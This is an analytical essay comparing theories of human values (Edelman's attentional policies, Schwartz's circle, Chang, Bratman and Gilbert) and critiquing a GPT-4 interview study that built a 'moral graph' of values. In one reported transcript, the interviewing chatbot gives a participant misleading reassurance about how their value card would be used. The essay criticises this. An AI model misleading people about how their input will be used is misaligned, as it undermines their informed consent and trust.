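On this view, the man was honest as a tactic on Monday, and by Tuesday his honesty was becoming entrenched. He would say that it had become part of a good life, but that might only mean that much else in his life had come to depend on it.

Ngo's critics replied that some goals depend on beliefs and others don't. Someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy will stop if they learn that it isn't, but people still want chocolate when they know it is bad for them. Strategies also don't always turn into ends, since many people work for years at jobs they never grow to love. And some ends don't begin as strategies, since some people love something the first time they try it. These are good reasons to keep the distinction between strategies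 and ends, but they don't show that it is sharp.

Edelman no longer seems to think the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic values is sharp. He told Clearer Thinking that they lie on "a bit of a spectrum", with a dense core of ways of living that reinforce each other. When his interviewer asked for an example halfway along, he suggested having a wife or girlfriend. He said people really value a number of ways of relating and connecting, which they could in principle piece together without a partner, although a partner is the best way to get them. Klingefjord and colleagues also concede in a footnote that the distinction is a bit vague, and they don't try to defend it. A vague distinction can still be useful, but anyone who uses it to sort policies needs a rule for the ones in the middle. If marriage is one of them, they include some of the most important things in people's lives.

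The line between means and values also blurs if, as *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* proposes, we understand actions through the values for whose sake people act, and not as means to ends. Such values are not merely things to promote. A driver might then watch the road out of respect for the people crossing it, so watching the road, Edelman's standard example of a means, would express a value.

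### When the tests disagree

The tests give different results for the sales manager's notebook. Her reasons are scattered, which suggests a constitutive policy, but she would gladly automate it, which suggests an instrumental one.

A nurse who watches her patients for signs of pain is a harder case. Her one main reason is that she doesn't want them to suffer. If their pain went away by itself, she would be pleased and get on with something else. She also keeps checking the results. Three of the tests therefore suggest that her attentiveness is instrumental. Yet she may well believe that it is part of being a good nurse, and many people would consider it one of nursing's most important values.

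Edelman could reply that looking at the patient's face is the policy itself, not a way of checking whether it works. That answers the test about checking results, but not the clone test. If a more observant colleague offered to take over, a good nurse would probably accept for the patient's sake. One who refused because she wanted to be the attentive one would pass the clone test, but she would be a worse nurse. The clone test works well for the cyclist, whose clone can't feel the wind for him, but badly for values that are mainly about other people.

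People also refuse to hand over many things they don't value. They would want to eat their own birthday cake, for example, rather than have a clone do it. The sarcastic brother would want to make his remarks himself, and he would give them his full attention. Imagining a clone can therefore help separate means from ends, but to separate values from pleasures, Edelman has to rely on the person's own judgement about what belongs in a good life.

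### People, places and habits

Someone who accepts Scheffler's view that valuing normally involves emotion may think Edelman has described only part of valuing. For example, a man who left his village forty years ago and never went back makes no choices there, so he has no policy about what to look for when making them. Yet he is distraught when he hears that a reservoir will flood the village. He clearly values the place, but it is hard to say which attentional policy his grief belongs to.

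Edelman's drafts contain the start of a reply. Edelman acknowledges that philosophers usually describe values as attitudes or criteria, but suggests that an attitude can also be seen as something a person does when evaluating or choosing. In the notes for the early draft, Edelman turns policies into statements about what matters. For example, "When you're with friends, attend to opportunities for honesty" becomes a statement that such opportunities are what matters with friends. Edelman also writes there that someone's choice of a policy can be used to assign value to things in the world, such as friends and quiet rooms.

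This seems backwards. Most people would say they listen closely to a friend because they value her, not that she has value because they have a policy of listening. A policy is also general. If all I valued were being vulnerable with friends, I would be happy to swap this friend for another who listened equally well. Similarly, the villager doesn't want a different village. Edelman could answer that he is only describing ways of living, and that love for a particular person or place is something else. But he would then have to give up the suggestion that policies and attitudes are interchangeable.

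A richer idea of attention would help Edelman more. *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (2024) describes attention as a kind of responsiveness that involves the whole body, as when we look up from a phone because someone has come in. It draws on Iris Murdoch and Simone Weil, who thought that training attention was an important part of moral education. If attending to a friend includes being moved by what she says, attention is closer to the emotions on Scheffler's list. But Murdoch and Weil recommended the training even apart from any particular object, while for Edelman the object is essential, since two policies differ in what a person following them looks for.

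Habits are a problem for a different reason. In *Two Things Oft Called Values*, Carla is so good at being vulnerable with her friends that she never pays attention to it. She therefore has no attentional policy, although we would normally say that she values openness more securely than a beginner does. The draft acknowledges that it misses cases like hers, but says a survey of many people would still pick up the value because others have to work at being vulnerable. *Footnotes 2* also suggests asking what a person would start attending to if they suddenly lost it. Both suggestions may help a researcher list what matters to a population, but they don't explain why openness should stop being one of Carla's values once she has mastered it.

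### Discovery or stipulation?

A critic may suspect that Edelman has redefined the word "values" rather than discovered what values are. There is some support for this suspicion, because in his older essay Edelman warns readers to put aside their previous ideas about the word before reading on.

Edelman has since proposed a way to test a definition of values. In *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, the host asks how anyone can define a grammar for values without building in their own. Edelman answers that a good grammar should be able to express the values we already know about and unable to express things that are plainly not values. He thinks his own grammar does well on both counts, since it can capture several styles of honesty but not a random phrase about flamingos.

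The grammar does less well with world peace, an item on Rokeach's list that it can't express as an outcome. Edelman would say that world peace is a social vision and belongs outside the category of values. But if he may remove an item from the list of known values whenever his grammar can't express it, no item could count against the grammar, so he needs a separate reason for leaving world peace out.

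In the same interview he offers a test for values that doesn't mention attention. Someone who likes vanilla and someone who likes chocolate don't want each other to change, while everyone wants a person who drives on the left in America to change. With values, people welcome the chance to learn, so someone who is bad at hiring may be glad of a mentor who does it more wisely. This matches common usage fairly well, though people do take wine courses to improve their taste. The test doesn't rule out world peace as a value, because a campaigner could also learn from someone with a wiser idea of what peace requires.

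In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a general case for restricting what counts as a value. They want AI systems, markets and governments to serve what people value, and argue that the usual ways of recording values are too loose for this. They propose replacing them with "thick models of value", which have enough structure to distinguish values from other things and to show how people reason about values.

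Their first complaint about preferences is that a ranking may reflect a value, but may equally reflect an addiction, a passing fad or pressure from others. Some economists try to correct for this by excluding choices made under the influence of addiction, or by "laundering" preferences to remove biases. But to decide what to remove, they need a view about what is good for people, which they can't get from the preferences themselves. And because rankings leave out reasons, two groups that disagree about free speech and content moderation seem to differ only in taste, even though each could give the other an argument for its position.

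The other complaint is about free text, which AI developers often use to tell a system how to behave. If a developer writes "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether the system should give the answers, which would help the student pass, or refuse, which might help them learn. Free text also lets in slogans. Someone who writes "Family Values" may be stating a position on child welfare or just showing which side they are on. When Rutt objected that language can include as much detail as anyone wants, Edelman agreed, but said you need a theory of values to know how much detail is enough.

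Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to limit what counts as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. The first is to restrict the subject or format. Edelman, for example, admits only criteria that are part of living well, so acquiring wealth would not qualify if it were only a means to something else. The second is to require a connection with real situations. A rule is a norm only if some community accepts it, and a value might similarly have to come from someone's struggle with a moral problem. The third is to ask whether something stays beneficial across many people, times and situations, as honesty tends to. The fourth is to admit a value only if it improves on another one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might arrive at respect for the person they are talking to, and so understand when each should come first.

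They compare these limits to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. They say that many theories combine all four, but the four can conflict. *Footnotes 2* mentions an electric blues guitarist who values "crispy licks". Listening for them may well be part of living well for that guitarist, which would satisfy Edelman's restriction. It would fail a requirement to be beneficial across many situations, because it is useful only to someone playing the guitar. A designer's choice between these limits therefore determines whether the guitarist's listening counts as a value. The paper describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

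The comparison with grammar is partly fair, because Edelman's format doesn't tell people to be honest or bold, and it can record a taste for danger as easily as a love of quiet. But it favours people who think a good life depends on how they live over those who think it depends on what they bring about.

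## When two people hold the same value

A format for recording values may allow entries for both your honesty and mine without settling whether we hold one value or two, just as a grammar can establish that two sentences are well formed without settling whether they mean the same thing. A similar question comes up within one person. The employee who wants to be brave and fair-minded with her manager may have two values, or a single value of dealing well with people that includes both.

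It can be unclear whether two people share a goal, just as it can with a value, but we know how to settle the question for goals. Two people have the same goal if the same outcome would count as achieving it for both. A couple who want to buy a certain house together share a goal. Two rival bidders for the house do not, although each would say "I want to buy that house", because neither would have what they wanted if the other got it. Goals can also be vague. Someone sent to buy bread may come home with rye when the household needed burger buns, because "buy bread" doesn't specify the kind, amount or price. But the shopper can ask, and each answer narrows what would count as success.

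A value that is a way of acting has no outcome to compare. Schwartz instead compares the motives behind people's values, and Edelman and his colleagues compare what people look for when they act on their values.

### Ten, fifteen or nineteen

Schwartz's theory groups values by motive. For example, loyalty to friends and helping the people around you both belong to benevolence because they serve the welfare of people you are close to. Two people therefore share a value if the same broad motive guides them, even if they act on it differently. The original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

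Schwartz arrived at ten values partly by reasoning about the needs that people and groups have to meet, and partly by mapping questionnaire answers. A computer program places each questionnaire item as a point on a flat surface, so that items people rate alike lie close together. The researcher then draws boundaries around the points that belong to each value, and the program doesn't determine where they go. When Schwartz presented the theory in 1992, he described the motives as a continuum and admitted that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". He and two colleagues later compared the circle of values to the circle of colours. On this view, achievement shades into power without a break, as orange does into red.

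In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values. They began with definitions that combined several ideas, such as universalism, which covered tolerance, justice and the protection of nature. They checked whether the items for each idea lay apart on maps from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries. They also consulted factor analyses, which test whether people's answers to a group of questions rise and fall together. They split universalism into three values. They kept stimulation whole, although its definition includes excitement, novelty and challenge, because the items for these lay close together. They made humility a separate value because the old questionnaires had counted it as part of tradition, although tradition's definition did not include it.

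To test the new scheme, they wrote three items for each of the 19 values and gave them to 6,059 people in ten countries, about two-thirds of them students. They dropped nine items that worked badly. A model with 19 factors then fitted the answers acceptably on a six-point scale and slightly worse on an eleven-point one. In 12 of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the values had their own regions on the map. On one combined map, humility shared a region with not wanting to upset people.

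The finer scheme revealed age differences within universalism. In one Italian sample, universalism as a whole had barely correlated with age (0.09). In a similar sample that answered the new questionnaire, older people cared more than younger ones about nature (0.26) and justice (0.17), but less about tolerance (−0.13). A pensioner and a student with the same universalism score may therefore care about different things.

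Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013), in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, arrived at 15 values by another method. They analysed an older 40-item questionnaire completed by two groups of students at the University of Gießen, 716 people in all. They looked for items that were more closely related to another value's items than to those for the value they were meant to measure. An item about being rich, for example, was meant to measure power but was more closely related to achievement. They also looked for values whose items split into separate clusters.

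Saris and colleagues divided some of their 15 values differently from the 2012 study, which had 19. They split achievement into getting ahead and gaining recognition, which the 2012 study had kept together, and treated benevolence as one value, which that study had split into caring for people and being dependable. Their total also depended on which questions the students had answered. Wealth and avoiding sickness had only one item each, so they left these as possible further values that would need more items to establish. Yet they counted tradition, although they had only one good item left to measure it.

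A continuum can still have natural groupings, just as houses along the whole length of a coast road can cluster into villages without exact boundaries. The factor analyses are some evidence that people's motives cluster in this way. But people tend to give similar answers to similar questions, and the 2012 study asked three similar questions about each value. Its questions on nature, for instance, are all about protecting the environment from damage. If the researchers had written three questions about animals and three about landscapes, they might have found two values instead of one.

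Schwartz and colleagues accept that there is no single correct number of values. They conclude that researchers may divide the circle into 19, ten, four or even two, depending on what they want to find out. The boundaries are not entirely arbitrary, though, because the data can rule out some divisions even if they can't show which of the others is best. The students' answers, for example, counted against grouping wealth with power, whatever the researcher's purpose.

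### Three kinds of honesty

Klingefjord and colleagues divide values much more finely. Because they define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies, they record each one on a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to. They want it to be easy to check who shares a value and who doesn't, so they count two cards as the same value only if someone following one would look for exactly the same things as someone following the other.

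They illustrate this with three cards, all of which most people would call honesty:

| Card | Summary | What the person looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match what I say to the strength of the evidence, and be ready to change my mind | Doubts that come from the limits of my methods; the humility of admitting where my understanding stops; the clarity of separating fact from speculation; the sense of purpose in revising a belief when evidence goes against it |
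| Honest Exchange | Notice how others could misread my words, speak carefully and invite them to respond | Precise phrasings, so that we discuss what I really meant; details that do justice to the subject; chances to admit the limits of my knowledge; openings for the other person to share theirs |
| Embodied Authenticity | Speak and act in line with my authentic self, even when it is hard | Sensations of openness or tightness that show whether I fully stand by my words; moments when the words ring true or clash with my inner sense of truth; chances to speak from the heart at some risk; the settled feeling when my words and actions fit my truth |

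Three people could give "honest" the same high rating on a questionnaire and still be honest in different ways. Suppose a friend introduces her new boyfriend to them at dinner and asks each of them the next day what they thought of him. Someone living by Epistemic Humility might say that he seemed kind, but that two hours at dinner can't show much. Someone living by Honest Exchange might call him quiet, realise that this could sound like a criticism, explain that they liked it, and ask what he is like at home. Someone living by Embodied Authenticity might start to say "lovely", feel their chest tighten, and admit that something about him had bothered them.

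They could also find fault with each other. The person who trusts the tightness in their chest may be entirely sincere but wrong about the boyfriend, while the one who keeps mentioning the evidence may never address what they feel.

The cards are clearly better than the bare word "honesty", but they leave some ambiguity, even though Klingefjord and colleagues claim that the policies on them are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid". Two people may both look for openings for the other person to speak, but one may mean pauses and the other direct questions. And "moments when words resonate in my body" may mean little to someone who has never noticed any. We can ask further questions, as with the bread. But the shopper can stop asking once any of the remaining loaves would do, whereas it is harder to tell when the remaining differences between two people's honesty no longer matter.

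The definition also leaves unclear what makes the items on a card *one* value, since it requires only that people often use them together in a shared context. A man who gives parties may always look out for guests standing alone and for a chance to play the piano, and consider both part of a good party. He could give up the piano without becoming less welcoming, which suggests he has two values, even though he always uses the two policies together.

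### No short, complete list

Edelman concludes that nobody can write a short, complete list of human values. Any short list has to use words like "community", "success" and "connection", and people can't tell from those words what to look for. It would also leave out millions of more specific values that only small groups of people have discovered. Klingefjord and colleagues add that people develop new values when they enter a new part of life, which would mean the list keeps growing. Medicine, for example, has its own values of bedside manner and informed consent, and nobody could have valued listening for crispy licks before there were electric guitars.

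Edelman's denial that there is a complete list of values is compatible with Schwartz's 1994 suggestion that virtually every item on existing lists of values from different cultures fits into one of his ten types. Schwartz proposes a complete set of categories, and each can contain many values, just as a library can sort all its books under ten headings.

The surveys support the headings fairly well. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups found the 19 values arranged in a circle. Its own study of 9,590 people in China found broadly the same circle, though some values lay in positions that the paper attributes to Chinese culture. People's answers were also much more consistent for some values than for others. On a common measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, the three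 items on protecting nature scored 0.81 and the three on humility only 0.47. People who agreed with one item about humility were not especially likely to agree with the others, so it is doubtful whether that heading covers a single thing, at least in China.

Even the list of headings may be incomplete. The 2012 revision added humility and "face", which means keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation. Health may need to be added too. Schwartz counted it as part of security, but in 45% of 255 samples it lay away from the other security items on the maps. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that it is a separate value whose meaning varies a good deal between cultures.

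The surveys don't show that people who share a heading share anything as specific as a card, and the cards don't fit neatly under the headings. Schwartz's older questionnaire counted "honest" as a sign of benevolence. That suits Honest Exchange, which involves care for the listener, but Epistemic Humility and Embodied Authenticity seem closer to self-direction, because they concern how people form their own views and stand by them. A single rating for "honest" may therefore mix several of the motives Schwartz distinguishes. The 2012 questionnaire no longer includes honesty among its benevolence items.

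Edelman's conclusion depends on his definition. If a value has to direct attention, then "success" is not a value, and a list of such words is not a list of values. Someone who uses "value" more broadly could accept everything he observes about attention and still think that 10 or 19 headings make a useful list. But the survey researchers can't treat the headings as a substitute for the entries under them.

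### Chang on conflicts between values

You may want to be both honest and tactful with your friend about her boyfriend. Ruth Chang's theory of what settles such conflicts suggests another view of what unites a value. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks how we can judge one option better overall when each is better in some respect. Suppose a philosophy department has one place left for a graduate student and must choose between Alyssa, who is original but somewhat unclear, and Bertrand, who is slightly clearer but not very original. Chang says that if Alyssa is the better candidate, it is because she has more philosophical promise. Originality and clarity are both parts of philosophical promise, which determines how much each counts.

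Chang proposes that we generally make such judgements in the same way. When we say that something is better "all things considered", the phrase stands in for a more comprehensive value that includes the competing values. For example, honesty and tact might both be parts of being a good friend, and what it takes to be a good friend would determine how much each should count in your answer.

Chang objects to the idea that honesty and tact have weights of their own, as physical forces have strengths, because something must first determine which values matter in a situation. Beauty is relevant to choosing a fashion model but not a philosopher, even if all the candidates are equally beautiful and it makes no difference to either choice. The weights also vary with circumstances. The price of lunch matters more if you have twenty dollars than if you have fifty, and without a more general explanation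 we would need a separate basic fact about how much it matters for every sum you might have. Chang thinks a purpose such as "get the best philosopher" won't provide that explanation, because it already relies on the value of being a good philosopher.

Many of these comprehensive values would have no name, but Chang argues that this is no reason to doubt them. She imagines two secretaries in 1950 comparing their bosses' behaviour. They agree that demanding sex in return for keeping a job is worse than joking about sex, but disagree about whether pin-ups are worse than pats on the head. They have no term for sexual harassment, but according to Chang it still determines whether their judgements are right.

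Chang admits that people could also invent a comprehensive value by combining whatever they liked. To guard against this, she imagines someone who has to choose between a corkscrew, an equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi, judging them by usefulness, mathematical beauty and taste. The person wouldn't know where to begin, because nothing unites the three. They could make up a formula, but nobody could say that its weights were mistaken. By contrast, someone who thought that philosophical promise was nine-tenths clarity would have misunderstood it, because the weights in a genuine value can be wrong.

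The theory doesn't explain what gives a value this unity. Chang compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines how the pieces fit together, and calls it "a deep axiological mystery" why some values form such a picture and others don't. Okapal's *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* criticises Chang's defence of the theory, including its reliance on this unity. The theory also has little practical use, since being told that some nameless value settles the matter won't help you decide what to say about the boyfriend. But Chang's claim is about what makes a judgement correct, not how to reach one.

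Chang's theory still points to a weakness in the cards. The secretaries are thinking of the same thing even though they disagree about what belongs to it and how much each part counts. Under the cards' test, people who look for different things hold different values. The friend who wants evidence and the friend who trusts the tightness in their chest would then each be describing their own value, not disagreeing about honesty. But they would probably say that they *were* disagreeing, and that one of them might learn from the other.

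### Is a refined value still the same value?

The question of whether two values are the same also arises when one person's value changes. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, for a given person and context, if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs to choose by the second. The new value may have clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it against something else that matters. They credit the idea of balancing to Chang, but for Chang, honesty and tact remain parts of the more comprehensive value and still have to be weighed. Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, someone who has learned to be a good friend can stop consulting honesty and tact separately, at least when talking to friends.

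They distinguish such a gain in wisdom from a shift in focus. In their example, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The parent first tries to instil discipline, looking for role models and for the sense of achievement that disciplined work brings. Later the parent tries to spark curiosity, looking for moments when the boy's eyes light up. This is a gain in wisdom if the parent wanted the boy to grow and achieve things all along and now sees that curiosity serves this better. If the parent then put a happy home first, that would be a shift in focus, because a happy home is a different good.

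The parent looks for different things at each stage, so by the test of the cards, instilling discipline and sparking curiosity are two values. But the parent has learned something only if they now better understand something they understood badly before. Here that is growth and achievement, which is about as broad as the headings on a questionnaire. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore need a broad value to describe moral learning, one that stays the same while narrower values replace each other.

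A strict reading of the card test would also produce an absurd number of values. A woman who has tried to be honest since she was twenty, and has noticed something new about honesty every year, would have held forty different values by sixty. Most people would say she has had one value and got better at it. Klingefjord and colleagues allow some leeway by treating two cards as one value if the people who wrote them would regard any difference as an oversight. That covers a detail the woman forgot to mention, but it would still count a new value when she discovered something about honesty at fifty.

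A better solution is to use one standard for comparing people and another for following one person over time. A woman's honesty at sixty may be the same value as her honesty at twenty because the later form grew out of the earlier one, with each change seeming to her an improvement in what she was already trying to do. That continuity would not make her honesty the same value as her brother's, even if both learned it from their mother. Over time, his may have come to involve looking for evidence, while hers involves looking for what she is afraid to say.

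### How finely to divide

Coarse values are widely held but offer little guidance. Nearly everyone would claim to be honest, but that hardly helps you decide what to say about the boyfriend. Honest Exchange gives much more guidance, but fewer people hold it. Part of this trade-off is logical, since everyone who fits a detailed description still fits it when some details are removed. Adding detail can therefore never make a value more widely held.

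Adding detail to a value can reduce the number of people who share it, but how much depends on the detail. Noticing whether a guest has had enough to eat is quite specific, yet hosts in many countries would probably recognise it. More detail doesn't always give better guidance either. A man may learn that his sister puts her phone face down when she is ready to talk. He then knows exactly what to look for with her, but this won't help him with a colleague.

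Survey researchers face a similar trade-off, though their gains from using narrower values have been modest. Schwartz and colleagues asked people whether it is hard to get ahead in life without a lot of money. The ten broad values explained 14.3% of the variation in the answers, and the narrower ones 16.5%. In one of the Gießen groups, Saris and colleagues found that valuing nature predicted all ten environmentally friendly behaviours they examined better than universalism did. For instance, its correlation with giving money to environmental organisations was 0.25, compared with 0.19 for universalism. This is unsurprising, because the universalism score also counts tolerance and world peace.

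How finely to distinguish values therefore depends on the purpose. A political scientist comparing 49 cultures needs values that people in all of them recognise. Klingefjord and colleagues want to guide an AI model's replies to people with particular problems, so they need values that distinguish one good reply from another. Two flatmates who both "value honesty" can rely on each other not to lie about the rent, but they would need to compare their values cards to know whether they will enjoy each other's frankness.

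Whether two people hold the same value depends on why we ask, but once we know the purpose, there is a right answer. The same is true of whether two readers have the same book. They need only the same title to discuss the plot, but the same edition to compare page numbers, and if the library wants its copy back, only that copy will do. So the flatmates may be wrong to think that they share a value in the sense that matters to them.

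People often leave out the purpose when they compare values. When someone complains that newcomers to a country "don't share our values", the newcomers probably recognise the same broad values but may rank them differently. If the complaint is about values as specific as the honesty cards, it may be true, but perhaps just as true of two neighbours who grew up on the same street.

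## Whether sources of meaning can be stated and shared as goals can

Two flatmates can compare their kinds of honesty only if each can say what they look for when they try to be honest. Edelman thinks people can do this, though not completely. In a footnote to Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Values, Preferences, & Meaning*, he says he wants to show only that sources of meaning, which he calls "meaning nuggets", "can be specified as clearly as goals". Nobody fully specifies a goal either, since someone who wants bread could always say more about which loaf. Edelman calls capturing a goal or a source of meaning "a bit of an art".

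One way to test this comparison is to ask what a listener can do with each kind of description. Suppose the employee tells her brother that she wants 55,000 a year. He can suggest ways of getting it, notice if she is about to settle for less, and find out afterwards whether she succeeded. If she tells him that she means to look for whatever she is most tempted to leave out, he can still help. He might guess that she will leave out the offer she had from a competitor, and ask her that evening whether she mentioned it. But no document will show whether she looked, in the way that a payslip would show whether she got the salary.

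This difference is real, but it concerns how easily other people can check sources of meaning and goals, not how clearly either can be stated. Some goals are just as hard for others to check. A woman who wants to stop envying her sister has a clear goal, but only she can tell whether she has reached it. Sources of meaning may be as easy to state as a goal like hers, though harder to verify than a salary.

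Edelman also accepts that his claim covers only what a person has already decided to look for. Some moments matter to people before they have made a policy of looking for anything, and he says he doesn't know how to collect these without losing touch with what people actually do.

### Telling, matching and holding together

To "share" a value can mean three things. A woman may tell her brother that in conversations she looks for what she is afraid to say. He may come to do the same in his own conversations, so that their values match. Or they may hold the value together, so that when he turns vague at their mother's bedside, she can say, "We agreed not to do this."

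Goals can be shared in the same three ways. A man can tell a rival bidder which house he wants. Thousands of strangers can each want to lose five kilos. Two friends can want to move a piano together, which is more than each of them wanting it moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates this last difference with a paranoid man who thinks that people are acting together to slight him. He is probably wrong, but it would be awful if they were.

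Values cards are mainly a tool for telling and matching. Philosophers of action have written more about what it takes to hold something together.

### Moving a piano

Suppose two friends intend to move a piano up to a third-floor flat. On Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, each intends that they move it, and that they do so partly because of the other's intention and through plans that fit together. Their plans wouldn't fit if one booked a crane while the other took the doors off. All this is common knowledge between them. Their reasons may differ, since one may want to play the piano and the other may want it out of his hallway.

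In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman describes how plans shape reasoning. Someone with a plan works out how to carry it out, rules out options that conflict with it, and tends not to reconsider it unless something new comes up. If the friends have settled on Saturday, they need to find straps and turn down lunch invitations for that day, and they shouldn't reopen the matter every evening.

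Bratman's 2004 essay on shared valuing extends the account from projects to policies about reasons. Just as the employee might have a policy of giving weight to fairness, a group can share a policy of giving weight to something when its members decide together. A couple might give weight to the sabbath when they plan their weekends, he because he thinks God requires it and she to keep the peace. On Bratman's view, they can value the sabbath together even though she sees nothing valuable in it, because their shared policy determines what counts in their joint decisions.

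*Deciding Together* describes a closer kind of joint deliberation, in which two people accept considerations as reasons they share as a pair, out of a special concern for mutuality. The couple might not be deliberating in this way if she only puts up with the sabbath.

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, bases sharing on an obligation to each other. Two people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other and both know that this has happened, as when one asks "Shall we dance?" and the other replies "Yes! Let's". Neither can then normally cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other keep it and to rebuke them for breaking it. If Anna and Marco are jointly committed to waiting for Roberta, Anna can say "Don't walk away!" and can point to the commitment if Marco asks what business it is of hers.

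People can jointly commit to a goal, a belief, or valuing some particular thing "as a body". They must then speak and act together as a single person with that attitude would. In Gilbert's example, Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, so Betty must not look amazed when he says he is about to prove an important theorem. She could presumably comply while privately doubting him. This may explain how a company can have "customer focus" as a value even if none of its employees cares much about customers.

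De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, objects that values have no special role in Gilbert's account. Gilbert treats having a value as believing that something has a certain worth, and the joint commitment unites people, so a joint commitment to a belief about the weather would unite them just as well. De Vecchi prefers the view of the phenomenologist Max Scheler, who held that people grasp values by feeling them, and that some values are easier to share because nobody has to divide them up, in the way that two people can both hear a whole song but have to split a loaf.

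Gilbert could reply that she set out to explain what makes an attitude *ours*, whatever the attitude is. Still, De Vecchi's complaint matters for sources of meaning, because neither her account nor Bratman's requires anyone to find anything meaningful. For the brother and sister to share frankness as a source of meaning, each must also judge that looking for the frank thing to say is part of living well, or of being a good brother or sister.

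Gilbert's account also makes a jointly held value look somewhat like a norm. If the sister is entitled to rebuke her brother for being vague, he has a strategic reason to be frank. Their frankness can still be a source of meaning if that isn't his only reason, but an interviewer would need to find out whether he would stay frank if his sister released him from the obligation.

The friends' shared goal is met once the piano is in the flat, and they would be delighted if a removal firm did the job for them. The siblings' shared value of being frank is never completed, and no one else can be frank for them. Being frank also requires their attention. The brother isn't doing his part if his mind is elsewhere, whereas one of the friends can carry his end of the piano perfectly well while thinking about lunch.

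### Five hundred Americans and a chatbot

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could put their values on cards, and whether people who disagree about politics would agree about which values are wiser. They wanted to find values that could guide an AI model's replies, and OpenAI funded the work. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

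Each participant picked one of three divisive questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. Another comes from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. The third is about which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider when replying. The chatbot usually began by asking what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. If they got stuck, it could ask about a time when they had lived by the value, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It also had instructions to check that the answers were constitutive and not merely instrumental. It then drafted a values card, which the participant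 could edit until satisfied.

Before showing anyone a new card, the system searched for an existing card that seemed to express the same value. If it found one, the participant saw that card instead and said how well it fitted. This left 85 distinct values.

To find out how the values were related, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another. It first worked out what both values were "really about", then what the change had clarified, and then what had become of the things the person used to look for. One story describes the parent's move from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity. Each participant read three stories chosen to be close to their own concerns, and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser.

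Klingefjord and colleagues linked two values when most people agreed that one was wiser than the other in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. The result, which they call a moral graph, has 100 links, including one from discipline to curiosity. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, participants also thought it was better to help someone confused about a choice engage with their confusion than to help them follow their intuition.

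There was little open conflict. The earlier report says that 71 possible links had enough votes to consider and that only two were dropped because people disagreed about the direction. The final graph contained one small loop, in which following the links to wiser values leads back to the start. The main results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
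| Thought their value had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Felt that the merged version of their card represented them well | 95% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |
| Gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |

Klingefjord and colleagues also had two groups of 300 people use pol.is, a website where participants vote on each other's comments. The interviews scored higher than pol.is on every relevant survey question.

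These figures suggest that people can say what they value. In about a quarter of an hour, nearly everyone arrived at something much more specific than "freedom" or "family", including people who began with slogans. The merged cards are also some evidence that different people's values match, since interviews with about 485 people produced only 85 values, and most people were content with a card that may have come from someone else's interview. The study is not evidence that any of them held a value together, because they worked separately through a website and made no commitments to each other.

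### What the figures leave open

The 97% figure shows that people will usually accept a card GPT-4 has written after talking to them, but it doesn't show that the card is accurate. People readily accept descriptions of themselves. In the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students what he said was an individual personality profile. The students rated the profiles above four out of five for accuracy, then learned that they had all received the same text.

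One of the study's transcripts shows how a card can leave out the main point. A participant begins by saying that abortion is murder. The chatbot asks for personal experiences, suggests several things the participant seems to value, and produces a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant agrees, "As long as the person is a Christian", and explains that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replies that the card would guide ChatGPT only with this participant and asks again. The participant says no. When the chatbot tries once more, the participant answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanks the participant for submitting the value.

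The card in the transcript doesn't mention this condition. The participant seems to value following the true religion, while the card describes following whichever religion one has. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because *OpenAI x DFT* says the aim was a single model for people of every outlook.

Edelman and colleagues later warned that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They were criticising methods that record values as free text, but their own interviews have the same problem. One way to check would be to show people their own card next to a stranger's, without saying which was which.

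*AI and My Values* (2026) describes a similar check. Participants compared pairs of charts of their values without knowing where each chart came from. In one pair, one chart came from their self-reports and the other from a language model's assessment of their conversations. Where the two differed, the researchers asked whether the participant had a blind spot or the model had got them wrong. The model inferred values from casual conversation, whereas the moral graph study interviewed people about them. But the same question applies to the cards. When a card differs from what someone first said, the interview may have helped them see something, or it may have attributed to them something they didn't mean.

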